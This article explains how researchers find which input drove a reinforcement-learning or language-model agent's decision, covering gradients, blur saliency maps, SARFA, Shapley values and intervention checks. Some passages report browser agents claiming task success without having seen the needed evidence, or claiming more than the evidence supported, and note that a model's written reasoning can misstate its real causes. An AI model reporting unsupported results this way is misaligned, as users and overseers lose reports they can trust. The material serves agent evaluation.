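# Which input drove an agent's decision, and was it the right one to rely on?

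## What does it mean to ask which input drove an agent's decision?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It may play a video game, steer a car or order goods from a website. Each choice usually depends on only some of what the agent observes. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning and, more recently, people who test agents built on language models try to find out which part a choice depended on and whether the agent should have relied on it. This matters in practice because an agent that relies on the wrong input can still take the right action, and it will look competent until that input leads it to a wrong one.

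### Agents, policies and features

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the standard setup. At each time-step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. It tries to maximise its total reward. If the agent has only partial information about the state, that information is called its observation. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. For complex problems it is usually a neural network, which nobody can understand just by reading it. States and observations consist of features, which are separately describable items such as a vehicle's speed or the colour of a light.

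In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) built a small traffic world with all of these parts. The agent drives across a grid towards a goal, behind another vehicle, with a traffic light on the way. It observes six features: its own location, the goal's location, the other vehicle's location and current action, and the light's location and colour. It can move forward or stay where it is. It loses 1 point every step. If it crashes or runs a red light, it loses 10 points and the episode ends. It gains 10 points for crossing the light correctly and another 10 for reaching the goal.

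An agent built on a language model goes through a similar loop. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho et al., 2026) describes agents that operate a web browser. At each step, the model receives the user's request, a screenshot, a text description of the page and a history of its earlier actions. It outputs the next click, keystroke or final answer. The browser carries out the action, and the new screen becomes the next observation. The features, such as a price, a review or a badge on a product photo, are less tidy than those in a grid.

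A simplified version of the traffic world has only two features, the light L (green or red) and the car ahead C (moving or stopped). The *light policy* goes when the light is green and waits when it is red. The *car policy* goes when the car ahead moves and waits when it stops. Because the driver ahead nearly always obeys the light, L and C agree 95% of the time in training. Suppose 1,000 moments at the junction divide up as follows.

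| Light (L) | Car ahead (C) | Moments | Light policy | Car policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | moving | 475 | goes | goes |
| red | stopped | 475 | waits | waits |
| red | moving | 25 | waits | goes, running the red light |
| green | stopped | 25 | goes, hitting the car ahead | waits |

A passenger on a short trip would probably notice no difference between the two.

### Two questions about one decision

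Suppose the agent waits at a red light behind a stopped car. Which feature made it wait is a question of fact about the agent. The answer is L if it follows the light policy and C if it follows the car policy. We can test this by turning the light green while keeping the car ahead stopped. The agent will set off if it follows the light policy and stay put if it follows the car policy. Forcing a feature to a chosen value in this way is called an intervention, and it breaks the feature's usual link with the others.

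Whether the agent *should* have relied on that feature is a judgement that measuring the agent can't settle. It requires a standard, such as traffic law or the wishes of the agent's user, so two people who agree on what drove a decision can still disagree about whether it was a good thing to rely on. The judgement can also change when the policy doesn't. If police officers wave a convoy through red lights, a car in it should follow the car ahead, so the car policy would be relying on the right feature there.

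Even the factual question can be hard to answer by watching the agent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example in which a vehicle reaches a junction where a road sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. Agent A follows the direction, and picks a side at random if it cannot see one. Agent B turns right if it sees either a direction of "right" or a distance of 10 miles. When the whole sign is visible, both turn right every time. When only the distance is visible, A turns right half the time, while B still always does. Their method, which gives each feature a number for its influence, therefore attributes A's turn entirely to the direction and B's equally to the direction and the distance. As Beechey and colleagues point out, the result depends heavily on what one assumes the agent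 would do with part of the sign missing.

The same junction also shows how a decision differs from its outcome. The left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign affects which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. An onlooker could still use the distance on the sign to predict the length of the trip, even if the vehicle never uses that distance. Beechey and colleagues therefore treat behaviour, outcomes and predictions as three different things to explain, and they criticise earlier work for often conflating them.

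### Right and wrong actions, right and wrong features

Both an agent's action and the feature it relied on can be right or wrong. The law requires drivers to wait at a red light on an ordinary road, whatever the car ahead does, so the light is the right feature to rely on there.

| At a red light | Agent relied on the light | Agent relied on the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Waited (right action) | the light policy | the car policy, behind a stopped car |
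| Went (wrong action) | a badly trained policy that takes red to mean "go" | the car policy, behind a car that runs the light |

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted a similar set of four in a language-model agent. They trained Marin-8B-Instruct to choose among options for a user, given a mixture of evidence the user had authorised and manipulative text from an outside party. Then they sorted 100 of its replies by hand. In 70, the choice was correct and the reasons rested on authorised evidence. In 8, the choice was correct but the reasons had weak support, and in 3, both the choice and the reasons were bad.

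The remaining 19 replies combined a wrong choice with well-grounded reasons, so a model can evidently look at the right input and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one, the user asked whether the evidence supported or refuted a claim of outside influence on a policy decision. The model cited a genuine report about how officials had reached the decision and answered "supported", but the evidence as a whole refuted the claim.

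These counts rely on the model's printed reasons, which may not be what drove its decisions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model's written reasoning can be persuasive and still misstate the causes of its decision. So the 8 are right answers with poor justifications, and it would take an intervention to find out how many of them came from the wrong input.

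### Why a score cannot reveal the feature

Ordinary testing misses cases where an agent takes the right action for the wrong reason. A score depends on what the agent does and what happens next, so two policies that choose the same action in every test situation get the same score, whatever each relied on. In the junction example, the actions match in 950 of 1,000 moments.

The two policies act differently in the other 50 moments, but their total scores are the same. The light policy hits 25 stopped cars and the car policy runs 25 red lights, so each gets 97.5% on a test that counts correct moves. A tester could examine the 50 moments separately, but would first have to suspect that it matters whether a policy follows the light or the car.

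More testing of the same kind does not help either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes how many different models can do equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source that the developers kept back from training). A training process that responds only to that performance will return an arbitrary one of them. In traffic where both policies score 97.5%, the score gives no reason to choose the policy that relies on the light over the one that relies on the car.

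Sometimes the worse model even gets the better score. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. The car's dashboard has an indicator that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the indicator is on. This matches the recordings very well but is useless on the road, where the indicator stays dark until somebody brakes. They found a similar problem in experiments with the Atari game Pong, where they added a symbol for the previous action to the screen. Copying agents with this extra information predicted held-out expert moves better than agents without it, but earned less reward when they played.

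Agents that learn from reward have the same weakness. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) show a Pong player that reaches the maximum score while using the position of its opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of behavior a failure to "learn to select actions for the right reasons".

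For language-model agents, the gap can be large. Nam and colleagues gave browser agents 220 tasks on live websites and checked whether the answer appeared to complete the task, whether the agent had seen the evidence it needed, and whether that evidence supported the agent's claims. The strongest agent, from Google's Gemini family, passed the first check on 83.2% of tasks and all three on 48.6%. On 12.7% of tasks, it appeared to succeed without having seen the necessary evidence, and on 21.8% it had seen the evidence but claimed more than the evidence supported. One agent confidently reported what the medical site WebMD says about burnout after reaching only a page of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout".

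The criterion is strict, and Nam and colleagues concede that it may under-credit answers that combine evidence with common sense. It is also lenient in one respect, because it can credit an agent that has the right page on its screen but answers from memory. A similar problem arises with actions. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that issues a refund without first establishing the evidence for it, so the action is a guess even though the rules permit the refund.

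Showing that an agent's success depended on a particular input requires changing that input. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) did this for answers that agents find while taking a test. They compared scores when a source contained the correct answer with scores when the same source contained a matching wrong value. In their basic setting, scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct value. Some of the agents' success therefore came from the value they found, though a reader who saw only a single overall score would have attributed it to their reasoning.

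### One decision or a whole policy

A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the agent waited just now, while a global explanation describes what the agent generally relies on across its whole policy. The two can differ. For example, a policy might follow the car ahead along most of a road and use the traffic light only at the junction. The car would be the dominant feature averaged over the trip, so using that average to explain what the agent did at the red light would give the wrong answer.

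*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses methods of both kinds on policies that choose treatments for patients with sepsis. One method cuts a feature's connections into the network and measures how far the modelled chance of survival falls, which shows how important the feature is to the policy as a whole. Another shuffles the feature's values among observations and checks whether the chosen action changes, which can also rank features for one particular state.

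The word "feature" has two meanings that are easily confused. Feature attribution, as Gajcin and Dusparic define it, assigns importance to input features, such as the colour of the light. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use "feature" for a pattern of internal activity that represents something, perhaps "safe to go", which a network might compute from the light and the car together. Finding such a pattern does not show that the decision depends on it. Chaduvula and colleagues note that methods for detecting concepts inside a network typically establish only association. In the junction example, a detector could identify the colour of the light from the car policy's internal activity with 95% accuracy because the car ahead usually obeys the light, even though the colour has no effect on what that policy does. Attribution to inputs can show that the light mattered,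 but not how the network got from the light to the action.

### From one choice to a sequence

An agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, whereas the labels given by a program that classifies photographs don't affect which picture it receives next. The agent's own behavior can therefore create misleading correlations between features.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes an agent in a corridor that must fetch a key from one end and open a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, collects it and walks to the door. It therefore always has the key by the time it nears the door, and location alone is enough to act on. If the agent has learned to rely on location and starts beside the door without the key, it heads for the door anyway. Location was linked to having the key only because of the route the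 agent took in training.

Sequences also make the cause of a failure harder to find, since the mistake may come many steps before the bad result. Chaduvula and colleagues compared explanations of ordinary classifications with those of language-model agents that handled airline requests and web tasks. For the classifier, attribution methods gave stable rankings of features. For the agents, the same methods showed which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but did not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a given run. Reviewing the log of each run worked better, and showed that agents had lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones.

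This comparison is weaker evidence against attribution than it seems, because when applied to agents, the methods used ratings of entire runs rather than the inputs to each step. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attribution at a single step can be informative if it comes with the actions available to the agent, the memory and retrieved text it had at that moment, and a way to connect the steps into an account of the whole run.

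## How is a feature's influence on a decision calculated?

Every feature attribution method compares a policy's output on its actual input with its output on a changed input. The methods differ mainly in how they change the input and which part of the output they measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and concludes that all of them depend on assumptions, so two correct calculations can give different numbers for the same decision.

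Most calculations start from numbers the agent produces while choosing an action. A policy network typically gives each available action a score, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Many agents also estimate their expected total future reward. The estimate for a state is its value, V, and the estimate for taking a particular action in that state is the action's Q-value, Q.

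### Gradients

The gradient for a feature is the rate at which an output changes when that feature changes very slightly and all the others stay the same:

gradient for feature i = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

Here f might be the score for "go" and xᵢ the brightness of one pixel. A large gradient means a tiny change in brightness would change the score a lot. According to *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Wang and colleagues introduced this method to deep reinforcement learning in 2016 by computing the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to a stack of game images. The calculation takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients of an output for all the pixels.

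A gradient measures the effect of a very slight change in an input, so it can miss an input that determined the decision. Suppose a vehicle brakes hard whenever an obstacle is closer than 20 metres. If the obstacle is 10 metres away, moving it by a centimetre makes no difference, so the gradient for distance is zero even though distance is the only reason the vehicle is braking.

Gradient maps of images can also be hard to read, because the change that raises a score fastest is often one that no real screen would show, as *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) points out. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) found that plain gradient maps of trained game-playing agents were noisy, while maps made by blurring parts of the same images highlighted mainly the ball and the paddle.

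A refinement called integrated gradients deals with the braking problem. It starts from a baseline input x′, perhaps an obstacle 50 metres away, and follows the straight line from there to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f / ∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

The line crosses the 20-metre mark, where the output changes steeply, so distance now gets credit. The numbers for all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the actual and baseline outputs.

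But someone has to choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show how this choice changes the attributions, using the function f = x₁ × x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1. We can read it as a policy under which a vehicle goes only if the light is green (x₁ = 1) and the road is clear (x₂ = 1). If the baseline is a red light and a blocked road, each feature gets an attribution of ½. If the baseline is a green light and a blocked road, the light gets 0 and the clear road gets 1. Both results are right. The first explains why the vehicle is going rather than waiting at a red light with the road blocked, and the second explains why it set off once the road cleared.

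### Blurring part of the image

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know how much the policy would change if it lost the information in one region of the screen. They take the current frame I and make a blurred copy A. Then they mix the two, pixel by pixel, using a mask M that is strongest at the chosen point (i, j) and fades out around it:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The new frame I′ is blurred near (i, j) and sharp elsewhere. If the ball in Pong is at that point, the blur spreads out its pixels and leaves the policy less certain where the ball is. The saliency of the point is half the squared distance between the action scores u before and after:

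S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

For example, if the scores for up, down and stay change from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the saliency is ½ × 1² = 0.5. The same calculation with V in place of u shows which regions matter to the agent's estimate of its future reward. Greydanus and colleagues score one point in each 5×5-pixel patch, so each 80×80-pixel frame needs 256 blurred copies.

The method uses a blur because cruder ways of removing information also add some. A grey square pasted over part of a photograph has its own edges and colour, and the grey might make a classifier more confident that the photograph shows an elephant. The difference between the two sets of scores approximates a gradient in the direction of the blurred image. The method therefore still uses a gradient, but only for visually meaningful changes.

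One agent beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Researchers watching it play thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The saliency map showed that, as the agent lined up this shot, blurring its own paddle changed its policy but blurring the ball hardly did. The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable, though a map alone cannot confirm that.

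### Effects on the chosen action

The blur score covers all the actions together, so a feature can score highly even if it had little influence on the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps two of Black's pieces. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's prospects worse whatever White plays, so V changes a lot and the queen looks important. Removing a particular black pawn leaves the bishop move as good as before but makes a different move, bishop to b4, more attractive.

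Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one term for each problem. The specificity term turns the Q-values into relative preferences and measures how far the preference for the chosen action â falls when the state s becomes s′, the same state with the feature removed:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If losing the queen lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the preferences don't change and Δp is zero.

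The relevance term leaves out the chosen action and compares the preferences among the remaining actions before and after the removal. Their difference D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. SARFA converts D into a similarity K between 0 and 1, then combines K and Δp so that the final score is low if either of them is low:

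K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

To illustrate the formula, suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 2, the two alternatives have Q-values of 1 and 0, and a knight supports the chosen move.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |

The specificity term eliminates the queen. With these numbers, the relevance term lowers the pawn's score only a little, and whether it should do so at all is debatable. Without the pawn, the agent would have preferred the other move, so someone who asks why it played bishop to b6 *rather than* bishop to b4 would want to know about the pawn. Zuo, Khan and colleagues argue in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that people usually look for this contrast between actions in an explanation. Puri and colleagues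 designed SARFA for the narrower aim of finding what makes the chosen move itself work.

SARFA maps helped people solve chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each. The players solved 72.4% with SARFA maps, 56.7% with no map and 40.8% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. This is evidence that SARFA highlights pieces that matter to the puzzle, but a map could do that without accurately showing what drove the agent's decision.

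Puri and colleagues also list several limits of SARFA. It works by removing pieces, so it cannot show that an empty square mattered. Some removals produce states that cannot occur, such as a chessboard without a king. SARFA also scores each feature separately, so it can miss effects that features have only in combination. Zuo and colleagues make the same criticism of the blur method.

For example, a cautious driving policy might wait whenever the light is red or the car ahead has stopped. When both are true, changing only the light or only the car's motion doesn't change the decision, because the other reason to wait remains. A method that changes one feature at a time would therefore give both features zero influence and fail to explain why the policy waits.

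### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament of 100 seats in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each party's Shapley value is ⅓ despite the difference in size.

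In feature attribution, the players are the features and the joint result is an output such as the probability of "go". Imagine that all the features start out hidden and that someone reveals them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when it is revealed. The size of that change can depend on what is already visible, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

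φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ], summed over all sets T that leave out feature i

Here n is the number of features, |T| is the number of features in the set T, and v(T) is the output when only the features in T are visible. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in T come before feature i. The second is the change in output when i is added to T. In the cautious policy, if hidden features default to a green light and a moving car, whichever of the two warnings appears first raises the probability of waiting from 0 to 1. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets ½.

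Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to the difference between the output for this input and the output with every feature hidden, and they always add up to that difference. Features that make equal contributions get equal credit, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. If a policy is a weighted mixture of two others, its Shapley values are the same weighted mixture of theirs. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties.

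The formula leaves v(T) undefined when some features are hidden. An ordinary policy network needs a value for every input, so the hidden features need substitute values, and the choice of substitutes can determine which feature gets the credit.

### How to fill in a hidden feature

In the junction example, L = 1 means the light is green, and C = 1 means the car ahead is moving. Each equals 1 half the time. Suppose both equal 1, and an agent follows the car policy, which never reads L, and goes.

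With both features hidden, the probability of "go" is 0.5, since the car ahead is moving in half of all moments. With C visible, it is 1. When only L is visible, the probability depends on how C is filled in. Filling in C from its correlation with L gives 0.95, because the car ahead is moving 95% of the time when the light is green. Drawing C from all moments, regardless of the light, gives 0.5.

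| Visible features | "Go", with C filled in from its correlation with L | "Go", with C filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L only | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| C only | 1 | 1 |
| L and C | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders to average. When the hidden feature is filled in from its correlation, revealing L first adds 0.45 and then C adds 0.05. Revealing C first adds 0.5 and then L adds nothing. The averages are

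L: ½ × (0.45 + 0) = 0.225

C: ½ × (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.275

With independent filling, L adds nothing in either order and C adds 0.5 in both, so L gets 0 and C gets 0.5.

The same policy, making the same decision, therefore gives the light either almost half the credit or none. The light policy gives the mirror image:

| Policy | Filled in from correlation | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Car policy | L 0.225, C 0.275 | L 0, C 0.5 |
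| Light policy | L 0.275, C 0.225 | L 0.5, C 0 |

The traffic light received 0.225, even though turning it red would have no effect on the vehicle. An inspector who saw that score could wrongly conclude that the vehicle takes the light into account. Independent filling separates the two policies completely, while filling in from the correlation separates them by only 0.05. To judge whether an agent relies on the right feature, an inspector therefore needs to know how the attribution method filled in the hidden features. Independent filling is the better choice for this purpose.

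The problem gets worse as the correlation gets stronger. If L and C agree in a proportion p of moments, the unread light gets an attribution of (p − 0.5) / 2. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the case of perfect agreement, in which both features get 0.25 and the attribution doesn't show which one the model reads. Ordinary testing is also least able to distinguish the two features in this case.

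Values based on correlation can mislead even when the features disagree. Suppose the light is red, the car ahead runs it and the car policy follows. C now gets 0.725 and L gets −0.225. The policy never read the light, but the negative value makes it look as if the red light counted against going and the car ahead outweighed it. With independent filling, L still gets 0 and C still gets 0.5.

This is consistent with the rule that a feature with no effect gets zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to v, the function with hidden features, and not to the policy itself. Revealing L changes v because L provides information about C, so L can get a nonzero value even if the policy ignores it.

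### The case for each choice

Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so to find an input's effect, one should intervene on it and leave the other inputs as they usually are. Forcing the light to green does not make the car ahead start moving, so C should keep its usual distribution. The method draws the hidden features together from real examples, which preserves their links with one another and breaks only their links with the visible features.

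This can create inputs that never occur. At the junction, a green light with a stopped car is uncommon but does occur. Other combinations may be impossible, and Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to an undefined state cannot be interpreted. They also doubt that the guarantee of zero for unread features matters much in practice, because neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly. For these reasons, they mainly fill in hidden features from their correlations with the visible ones.

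The objection matters more for some inputs than for others. Nobody needs to know how a chess program would play without a king. But if an agent might later encounter a moving car at a red light, an inspector should examine how it responds to that combination, however rare it was in training.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each choice suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Then they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced them with their average values one after another, to imitate an applicant trying to look less risky. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent filling, because the other ranking spread credit to features the model did not use.

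In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. This time, filling in values from correlations recovered more of the 40. That suits a biologist, who wants to find the genes that affect the response in nature, whether or not a particular model used them. Someone judging an agent is in the same position as the loan applicant, because they need to know what the agent's own policy relied on.

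An inspector can still learn something about an agent by filling in features from correlations. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over "indirect influence", in which one side favours crediting features that have no direct effect because this can expose a proxy. The classic case is redlining, where lenders turn down applicants from certain neighbourhoods and thereby discriminate by race without using race as an input. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health data to predict deaths without giving it body mass index, and values based on correlation still credited that feature because it was related to others that the model did use. Such credit shows that a model's output carries information about a feature, but it does not prove that the model uses the feature.

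Correlation can mislead even when the goal is to learn about the outside world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In its simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 133 fits both a healthy patient who ate 120 units of carbohydrate and a diabetic who ate 20. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes, and ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates appear to count against the disease. Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the other features as if someone had set their values directly, which reduces the breakfast's contribution to zero. Their method requires knowing which variables cause which, and this generally can't be determined from the data alone.

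### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

An attribution also depends on which output it explains. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), and their 2025 version calculates behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately:

- **Behaviour** is the probability of a particular action. With some features hidden, SVERL averages this probability over all the states that match the visible features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
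- **Outcome** is the reward that the agent can actually expect. SVERL supposes that the agent acts on the visible features alone whenever it is in the state under study, and on full information everywhere else.
- **Prediction** is an estimate of that reward, made by the agent or by an observer. SVERL averages the estimate over the matching states, but the agent keeps acting on full information throughout.

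In each case, the average fills in hidden features using the correlations between features in the states the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that the averaged policy imitates the original with the lowest mean squared error possible for an agent that sees only the remaining features. They also accept that the calculation could instead fill in hidden features independently.

Their road-sign example shows how the three can differ. The vehicle passes a sign that points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, then one that points left and gives 2 miles. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the destination, so it can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second.

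| Visible at the first sign | Probability of turning right | Actual expected reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| direction only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| distance only | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Shapley value of each feature** | **+0.25** | **0** | **−0.25** |

The sign makes a right turn more likely, so both features get positive values for behaviour. They get zero for the outcome because the routes are equally long, so either turn earns 8 points. They get negative values for the prediction because an observer who didn't know the vehicle's position would guess 8.5, the average of 8 and 9, and either feature shows that the vehicle is at the less valuable junction.

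At the second sign, the outcome does depend on the features, because a wrong turn there takes the vehicle off the map. Without the sign, the vehicle would turn the wrong way half the time, and its expected reward would fall from 9 to 4. Splitting that difference of 5 equally between direction and distance gives each feature an influence of 2.5.

The behaviour column has the same weakness as the junction example. The vehicle follows only the arrows, but the distance gets 0.25 because 10 miles always goes with a right turn on this route. Testing whether the vehicle uses the distance would require showing it a sign that points right with a distance of 2 miles.

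Confusing the targets can produce wrong explanations. Beechey and colleagues built a small grid in which the best move is always north, so the agent's position cannot change what it does. Attributing its Q-values still gives the vertical coordinate −0.5 in the squares further from the goal, because less reward is available from them. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, attributing the prediction instead misses inputs that matter. Every game ends in a draw if the agent plays well, so the predicted reward never varies and every square gets zero. But in a position where the agent must block a winning line or lose, attributing the outcome gives most credit to the opponent's two marks, which force the block.

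Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour values average zero over the states an agent visits, because each value measures a departure from the agent's own average. A feature that raises the probability of "go" at some moments must therefore lower it at others. To rank features across a whole policy, one can average the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs, as Chen and colleagues did with the genes.

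### The cost of exact values

Each feature can be visible or hidden, so n features form 2ⁿ different sets, and an exact Shapley value uses the output for every set. Two features require only the four rows of the junction table. The six-feature traffic world described earlier would require 64 outputs, and 20 features require just over a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. For an agent, each output is an average over states, so the computation for one explanation grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states.

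The usual shortcut is to sample orders at random and average over those. The estimate is correct on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many samples. The calculation also has to start again for each new decision and whenever the policy changes.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to do the calculation instead. Their method, FastSVERL, uses two networks to explain behaviour. The first receives a state in which a special marker replaces the hidden features, and learns to predict the probability that the full policy would give an action. Many states look alike once some of their features are hidden, so the network's best possible prediction is the average probability across those states, which is the v(T) that the Shapley formula needs.

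The second network takes a complete state and outputs a contribution for every feature. Training uses random sets of features and adjusts the network so that the contributions in each set T add up, as nearly as possible, to v(T) − v(none), the change from revealing that set. A final correction spreads any remaining discrepancy equally over all the features. The junction example shows why this works. Revealing L alone adds 0.45 and revealing C alone adds 0.5, a total of 0.95, but revealing both adds only 0.5. Subtracting half of the 0.45 surplus from each leaves 0.225 for L and 0.275 for C, which are the exact Shapley values.

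Calculating a feature's influence on outcomes takes a third network, because hiding information in one state can affect rewards many steps later. This network learns the expected reward of an agent that has partial information in that state and full information elsewhere.

Beechey and Şimşek measured the networks' error in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all the networks. That bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, enough to reverse the order of 0.225 and 0.275. Networks trained on the approximate output of an earlier network were also less accurate than those trained on exact values, so errors accumulated.

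They then trained the two behaviour networks on much larger versions of the game:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the first network | Updates for the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of sets grows from about 17 million in the first row to 69 billion in the last, but training takes hardly any more computation. Once trained, the second network explains any decision in a single pass. Its accuracy at this scale is unknown because nobody can compute the exact values to compare it with. A low training error shows only that the second network is consistent with the first.

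If the agent is still learning, the explanations have to be updated as its policy changes. In the small game, their error rose sharply when the policy changed quickly and the explaining networks received only one or two updates per policy update. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low.

Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network's output with the policy's action probability in one random state that matched the visible features. Each draw is a poor estimate of the average, but the errors cancel out over many training steps. In the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values. Both versions fill in hidden features using their correlations with the visible ones, so even a perfectly trained network would give 0.225 to the light, which the car policy doesn't read.

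## How can an attribution be checked against what the agent really uses?

An attribution can be mathematically correct and still mislead, like the Shapley value of 0.225 for a traffic light that the car policy never reads. Sarpong and Commey list, among the usual tests, whether the attributions add up to the change in the output. Shapley values always pass this test, even when they credit the wrong feature.

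A better test is to change an input and see whether the agent responds as the attribution implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training included inputs altered in that way. The light's score of 0.225 fails the first condition, since turning the light red has no effect on the car policy. The second condition guards against reading meaning into a network's response to inputs it never learned to handle.

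### Planting a cue

Researchers can check a saliency map most easily when they already know what the agent uses. Greydanus and colleagues set up such a case by adding "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. They trained two groups of agents to copy a strong player. For one group, the brightness of the pixels indicated the player's most likely action. For the control group, the pixels varied at random, so the agents had to learn from the game itself. After 3 million frames of training, every agent matched or beat the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play.

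The saliency maps differed clearly between the two groups in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents that had learned from them. To test whether non-experts could use the maps, Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one from each group. The students watched the videos first without maps and then with them, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy.

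| | Chose the agent with hints | Chose the control agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

After watching plain videos, 67.7% of the students thought the agent with hints relied mainly on the ball. After seeing the maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels, but a quarter still chose the flawed agent as the more robust one. Because everyone saw the plain videos first, some of the improvement may come from having a second look.

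The test was also an easy one for saliency maps, because the hint pixels were separate from the game and had no legitimate use. Any saliency there was suspicious. If an agent had misused the ball's position instead, its map would have highlighted the ball, as it does for an agent that plays well.

### Does the map depend on the agent?

A saliency map can also persuade people without reflecting the agent at all. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested for this by replacing an agent's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that describes what the agent learned should change a lot as the parameters are replaced. They tried five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games.

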